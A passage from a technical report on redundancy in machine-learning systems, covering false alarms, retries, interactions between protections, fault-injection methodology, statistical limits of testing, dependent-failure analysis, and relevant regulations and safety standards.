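For the Llama model, the strictest limit detected every fault but made the system repeat about one in six fault-free steps. For the Qwen model, it added false alarms without detecting any more faults. Xia and colleagues chose a limit of 2.5 because it produced no false alarms for either model in 200 steps. With a sample of 200 steps, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

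A false alarm in training wastes time, but in a service it may leave the user without an answer. For example, the combined safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested refused most harmless requests. Strict agreement is even harder to achieve with diverse versions, because they often disagree near a limit.

A system can reduce the loss of service by using stricter checks for actions that could do more harm. An agent might read a file if two of three models approve, but delete it only if all three do. A car can slow down when its detectors disagree and make an emergency stop only when the evidence is stronger.

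### Retries, deadlines and actions

Repeating a computation can use up the time a system needs to switch to a spare. Suppose a car must begin braking within 100 milliseconds, its detector needs 20 milliseconds per run, and switching to the spare takes 30 milliseconds. The detector can run three times and still leave time for the switch, but after a fourth run the switch would finish too late.

The number of repeats can also be hard to predict. Most steps in MAKER needed only a few votes, but one needed 18 rounds of voting. A system with a deadline therefore needs a limit on the number of votes and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.

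Retries can multiply when several layers of software use them. If an application makes three attempts, and on each attempt a server tries three times to reach a model, one request can turn into nine. If the original problem was too much traffic, the extra requests make it worse. It is safer to allow retries in only one layer and to tell the other layers how much time remains.

Retrying an action with a different model makes a duplicate harder to recognise. Suppose an agent orders a payment but receives no confirmation, so another model tries again. If the first model described the payment as "invoice 17" and the second describes it as "March delivery", a bank that checks for identical orders would not detect the duplicate. The bank can reject the second order if the application gives the payment a reference number before calling either model and both orders include it.

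When several models work in parallel, the system should hold the vote before taking any action. Three agents can each propose a payment, but only one component should make it. That component has no backup while it is working, so it needs its own protection. These examples are based on reasoning, and the right design depends on whether the outside service recognises reference numbers and lets the application check the status of an action.

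### Low precision and spare capacity

Low-precision floating-point numbers save memory and time, but their rounding errors can prevent checksums from detecting faults, as the experiments with bfloat16 showed. Khosla points out, however, that checksums are exact in integer arithmetic, which has no rounding error. Replacing 16-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers can therefore make a checksum more reliable, if the registers for the sums are large enough.

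The number format also limits other protections. TrainSDC multiplies gradients by 32,768 to make bit flips less harmful. This works in bfloat16, which can represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. The largest number in float16 is 65,504, so the same multiplication would turn any gradient of 2 or more into infinity. Xia and colleagues choose the factor from the range of gradients they measure, so changing the format requires a new factor.

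Compression can free enough memory for extra copies. Three copies of a 4-bit weight take up 12 bits, less than one 16-bit weight. But the compression may make the model less accurate on every input, and all three copies share the resulting mistakes. Whether the extra copies are worth any lost accuracy depends on how often the memory fails.

Two protections may also rely on the same spare capacity. SpareTrain repeats computations while GPUs would otherwise be idle, and ReCycle uses idle time to do the work of failed machines. If a cluster used both, the remaining GPUs would have less idle time for repeated computations after a failure, so checking for silent errors would slow training more. To limit the slowdown, the system could repeat only the most important computations, such as those for the queries and keys, until a replacement arrived. This conflict is an inference, since neither system's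 tests included the other.

### Combinations that help

Some methods work better together. TrainSDC's three protections were enough against large faults only when combined. When Xia and colleagues tested each one separately on the Llama model, recomputing the queries and keys or comparing signals across GPUs left the final loss about 0.09 above the fault-free value, and scaling the gradients led to infinite values.

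SpareTrain is another useful combination, because it compares results that training already computes twice to save memory.

A system can also combine exact copies with different versions. It might run each of three models on two identical chips, compare each pair of results bit for bit, and then take a vote among the models. The exact comparison detects hardware faults, and the vote can correct learned mistakes. This avoids much of the conflict between diversity and comparison, but each input requires six runs. Kharchenko and Odarushchenko's formulas assume that failures at the model and software levels are independent, so a second model improves the system by the same factor whether or not the underlying software is also diverse.

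The order in which a system uses its methods matters too. When a checksum flags an error, the system can first repeat the computation. If the error disappears, it was probably transient, and if it returns, the system can switch to a spare. Most brief faults then require only one repeat, which leaves the spares for lasting faults.

### Testing combinations in pairs

Developers usually test each protection on its own, so they cannot tell whether it interferes with another. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Szyller and Asokan, 2022) proposes a test for pairs of protections. It measures the model's accuracy and each protection's effect, first with one protection at a time and then with both. The two protections conflict if any measure falls by more than the limit set for it.

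The test covered security and privacy methods, not redundancy. One method was a watermark, which an owner creates by training a model to give chosen labels to 100 unusual images. If a suspected copy gives the same labels, the owner can show where it came from. Another was differentially private training, which limits how much a model can learn from any one example. The two have opposite aims, since the watermark works only if the model memorises particular examples.

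Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models on three image datasets, repeating each combination ten times and using statistical tests to separate real changes from chance. Private training greatly weakened the watermark on all three datasets. The models' accuracy stayed close to what private training alone achieved, so a test of accuracy would have missed the conflict. Relaxing the settings did not produce a good compromise. Changing how the ownership check worked avoided the conflict with private training, but the same approach failed for training against adversarial images.

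The method would suit redundancy with a few changes. Engineers would need to inject faults, because on sound hardware two protections may seem compatible only because there are no faults to handle. They would also need to measure withheld answers and response times as well as accuracy. Szyller and Asokan assume that a protection cannot work better in combination than alone, but TrainSDC's results show that redundancy methods can, so the test should record improvements too. Testing pairs also misses problems that occur only with three or more methods, and the number of pairs grows quickly, with eight methods forming 28 pairs.

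The matrix shows the main conflicts and useful combinations, with each pair listed once. "Measured" includes simulations, "observed" refers to Anthropic's incident, and "reasoned" includes calculations.

| | Structural redundancy | Version redundancy | Temporal redundancy | Dynamic reconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural redundancy | Conflict: rounding hides errors from checksums (measured) | Conflict: different models or chips prevent exact comparison (reasoned; related case observed). Helps: exact copies within each version (reasoned) | Conflict: both need extra computing capacity (reasoned). Helps: comparisons across GPUs detect faults that selective repeats miss (measured) | Conflict: masking hides the need for a replacement (reasoned; related case observed). Helps: copied state lets a spare resume quickly (measured) |
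| Version redundancy | | Conflict: strict agreement withholds sound answers (measured) | Conflict: a second model may repeat an action in a different form (reasoned). Helps: altered inputs let a repeat expose some learned mistakes (measured) | Conflict: the switch may choose the wrong version, and state may not transfer (reasoned). Helps: restarts repair damaged models in a voting group (measured) |
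| Temporal redundancy | | | Conflict: retries in several layers multiply (reasoned) | Conflict: rollback may restore saved corruption, and retries may leave no time to switch (reasoned). Helps: an error that returns shows that a spare is needed (reasoned) |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | | | | Conflict: a restart can erase the history that a fault detector needs (reasoned) |

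## How can the benefit of redundancy be measured and certified?

Engineers have to cause faults deliberately to test a protection, because real ones are too rare to wait for. *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2024) estimated that radiation in geostationary orbit flips each one-bit register of an AI accelerator about once in 10,000 years. The largest accelerator in the study had 4,648 such registers, so one would flip about every two years. Fault injection can produce thousands of faults in a day. Experimenters inject faults in four main ways.

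| Method | What the experimenter changes | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Bits in the network's weights or intermediate results | Fast, and needs no knowledge of the chip | Ignores how a fault in a circuit becomes a wrong number |
| Instructions | A register used by one instruction on a real processor | Runs on current chips and also causes crashes | Can't reach hidden parts such as the scheduler |
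| Circuit simulation | A signal inside a simulated chip | Shows the path of each fault | Very slow, and requires the chip's design |
| Particle beam | A real chip, by bombarding it with neutrons | Real faults in any part of the chip | Shows only the final output |

In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) put Nvidia GPUs in beams almost a billion times as intense as natural neutron radiation at sea level. They kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two particles rarely disturbed the same run. They also cite an estimate that simulating a GPU's circuits for one set of matrix multiplication tests would take 480,000 hours.

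### Why the methods give different results

Software injection can overstate the danger because many circuit faults disappear before they reach the software. For example, a flipped bit in a register that holds a weight does no harm if the chip multiplies that weight by zero. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) compared software injection with simulated circuit faults on ten image classifiers, using nearly 42 million faults. On average, 2.98% of software faults changed the classification, but only 0.55% of circuit faults did. The ratio between these rates ranged from 1.6 to 11 across the networks, so no single correction factor would work. The tool simulates only the circuits that perform the affected part of a calculation and runs the rest as ordinary software, so it was only 6% slower than software injection.

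Injecting single bit flips can also understate the danger, because one particle may corrupt many numbers. A GPU runs threads in groups of 32, and a fault in the circuit that schedules a group can affect all 32. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected single flips, random values and faults affecting a whole group into the object detector YOLOv3. This mixture caused 3.5 times as many wrong detections as single flips alone in 16-bit arithmetic and 8.7 times as many in 32-bit arithmetic.

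The researchers report that the mixture of injected faults closely matched the beam results. However, they injected equal numbers of each fault type, though nothing suggests that the types are equally common in nature, and they used only images on which the beam had already caused wrong detections. The match is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, but the beam tests do show that one particle often corrupts several numbers.

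Permanent faults produce yet another pattern of errors. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated the logic gates of a data-centre GPU with one signal stuck at 0 or 1. Of the wrong values in the output, 51% were zeros, 48% were other ordinary numbers, and 1% were infinite or NaN. Single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers, and the exponent bits flipped least often. Many tests of checksums and training monitors have used single-bit flips or infinite values, so their detection rates may not apply to worn or defective chips.

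These percentages count wrong values rather than faults. About 25,000 cases of corruption produced 600 million wrong values, so faults that spoiled a whole output dominate the totals. A single NaN can reveal a fault, so a check for NaN might detect more than 1% of faults. The share of zeros may also be lower in practice, because the test memory initially contained zeros and a fault that prevented a calculation left them there. In a real program, the same memory might hold old results.

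### What a fault-injection study should report

A study should first describe its fault model, meaning the kinds of fault it injects, where and how often. It should also define failure. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, any change to the generated text counts as silent data corruption, even if the answer is still right. In simulations by Jonckers and colleagues, up to 18% of bit flips in one group of registers changed a digit classifier's numerical output, but hardly any changed the digit it chose.

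The number of injections determines how precise the result is. If a fraction p of faults causes failure, estimating p to within ±e at 95% confidence takes about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/e²

injections. For p = 0.5% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this is about 19,000. Estimating the rate separately for each bit of a 32-bit number in each of 50 layers would take about 31 million.

*TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by dividing the values in each layer into ranges where a flip has a similar effect. It injects more faults into ranges that are common or where the effect is hard to predict. Each range is weighted by its share of values times √(r(1 − r)), where r is the estimated risk. If 90% of values lie in a range with a risk of 0.01 and 10% lie in a range with a risk of 0.5, the second range receives 36% of the injections. On average, the method needed 45 times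 fewer injections than an earlier method when testing intermediate results, and 11 times fewer when testing weights. The study did not test whether single flips are realistic, so the method gives a precise answer only for the chosen fault model.

Coverage depends on which faults the study counts. Suppose 900 of 1,000 injected faults are harmless and a protection handles 95 of the other 100. It covers 95% of the harmful faults, but counting the harmless ones as successes would raise the figure to 99.5%. With only 100 harmful faults in the sample, the true coverage of harmful faults could be from about 89% to 98%.

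The study should also report how much more time, energy, memory and chip area the protected system uses than the same system without protection. This overhead can offset the benefit because a longer calculation or a larger chip is exposed to more faults. If a protection cuts the share of faults that cause failure from 1% to 0.6% but doubles the number of faults per task, failures per task rise by 20%, although the two percentages alone would suggest an improvement.

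Finally, the study needs results without injected faults, including accuracy, false alarms and withheld answers. If real faults corrupt one run in a million and a check raises a false alarm once in 10,000 runs, the system will have about 100 false alarms for every real fault. For diverse models, the results should also include how often they fail together and how accurate the best single model is, since even high redundancy effectiveness doesn't show that the vote is more accurate than that model.

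### What a million successful tests prove

If a system fails each test with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is at least 5% only if p is at most about 3/n. A million tests without a failure therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion tests without a failure. A new version of the model must be tested from scratch unless engineers can show that the old results still apply.

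The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces a million in just over nine hours, but successive images are almost the same. If each ten-second scene counts as one test, the million images amount to 3,333 tests, and the bound rises to about 9 × 10⁻⁴.

The bound applies only to the mixture of inputs in the tests. Suppose 1,000 of the million independent tests took place in snow. Passing them all shows only that the failure rate in snow is below about 0.3%. If the car then moves to a region where a fifth of its driving is in snow, snow alone could cause an overall failure rate of up to 6 × 10⁻⁴, 200 times the original bound. Random testing gives no such bound for attacks, because an attacker looks for the inputs that fail.

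### Why multiplying two failure rates needs evidence

Suppose two detectors have each passed a million independent tests, so that each has a failure rate below 3 × 10⁻⁶. If the detectors failed independently of each other, multiplying these bounds would show that they fail together less than 9 × 10⁻¹² of the time. But if only 1% of their failures had a common cause, the joint rate could be 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times higher. Without evidence about how dependent their failures are, an engineer can claim only that the detectors fail together no more often than the better one fails.

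Testing the pair can't directly confirm such a low joint failure probability, because that would take about 330 billion tests without a joint failure. Joint tests can still reveal strong dependence, but the argument that the two fail independently must also draw on their design.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, therefore requires an analysis of dependent failures. These include common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one component's failure makes another fail. Engineers identify what could link components that are supposed to be independent, add measures against each plausible link, and provide evidence that the measures work. The table applies this analysis to a camera detector and a lidar checker, and its last two rows adapt the analysis to machine learning.

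| Possible link | How both could fail | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | One power supply stops both computers | A test that cuts each supply in turn |
| Environment | Road spray covers both sensors | Joint tests with realistic spray |
| Communication | One component floods the network with messages | Fault injection into the network |
| Identical parts | Both use a software library with the same bug | A list of shared parts and versions |
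| Training data and labels | Both models learned from the same wrong labels | Records of the data's origin, and a check of the labels |
| Specification | Both teams left out wheelchair users | A separate review, and tests for each group |

The standard allows designers to divide a strict safety requirement between two components, each developed to a lower safety level, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. Two copies of the same software generally don't qualify. Aviation engineers similarly use common mode analysis to check each place where a safety calculation assumes that two failures are independent.

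### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article doesn't require redundancy, prescribe a number of channels or set a maximum failure rate. However, the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

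These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's report *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law.

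The Act leaves road vehicles and civil aviation mainly to their own safety rules, so Article 15 does not apply directly to the pedestrian detector in a car. When the EU updates those rules, it must take the Act's requirements into account.

### Safety standards for machine learning

Older safety standards assume that engineers can trace a program's behaviour to its instructions, which they can't do for a trained model. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis of certification to models that stop learning before they enter service.

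ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is the main general document on functional safety and AI. It covers redundancy, diverse models and supervision by a simpler function that keeps the system within safe limits. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance but no requirements that a product could be certified against. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add such requirements and was still a draft in 2025.

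For cars, ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on AI. In aviation, the European safety agency EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them. Its suggestions include monitoring the output during operation and switching to a conventional backup when necessary. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been preparing a joint aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983.

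### What practitioners have used

In October 2020, Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed five software architects who worked for Finnish companies and had experience mainly in media, banking, telecommunications and consulting. Four had seen voting in use, usually inside a single model, where the surrounding software couldn't read the separate votes. Two preferred a multi-armed bandit, which sends more requests to the models that do best and fewer to the others. This helps when conditions change, but it doesn't check each answer.

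Simpler measures were also common. All five architects mentioned monitoring the statistics of incoming data, and one had used a default output, such as showing the most popular items when a recommendation model fails. Another occasionally ran a model on registered users and compared its predictions with their profiles to measure its accuracy during operation. The architects described cost as an obstacle to redundancy, and some customers became nervous when developers brought up fault tolerance early in a project.

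The interviews predate the widespread use of language models, and a sample of five architects is too small to show how common any method was. More recent accounts, such as ByteDance's description of its standby machines and Anthropic's report on its server faults, come from companies that run large systems. They give more technical detail than the interviews but mostly cover hardware and the software that runs models, so they contain little about how often companies use several models to check one another.
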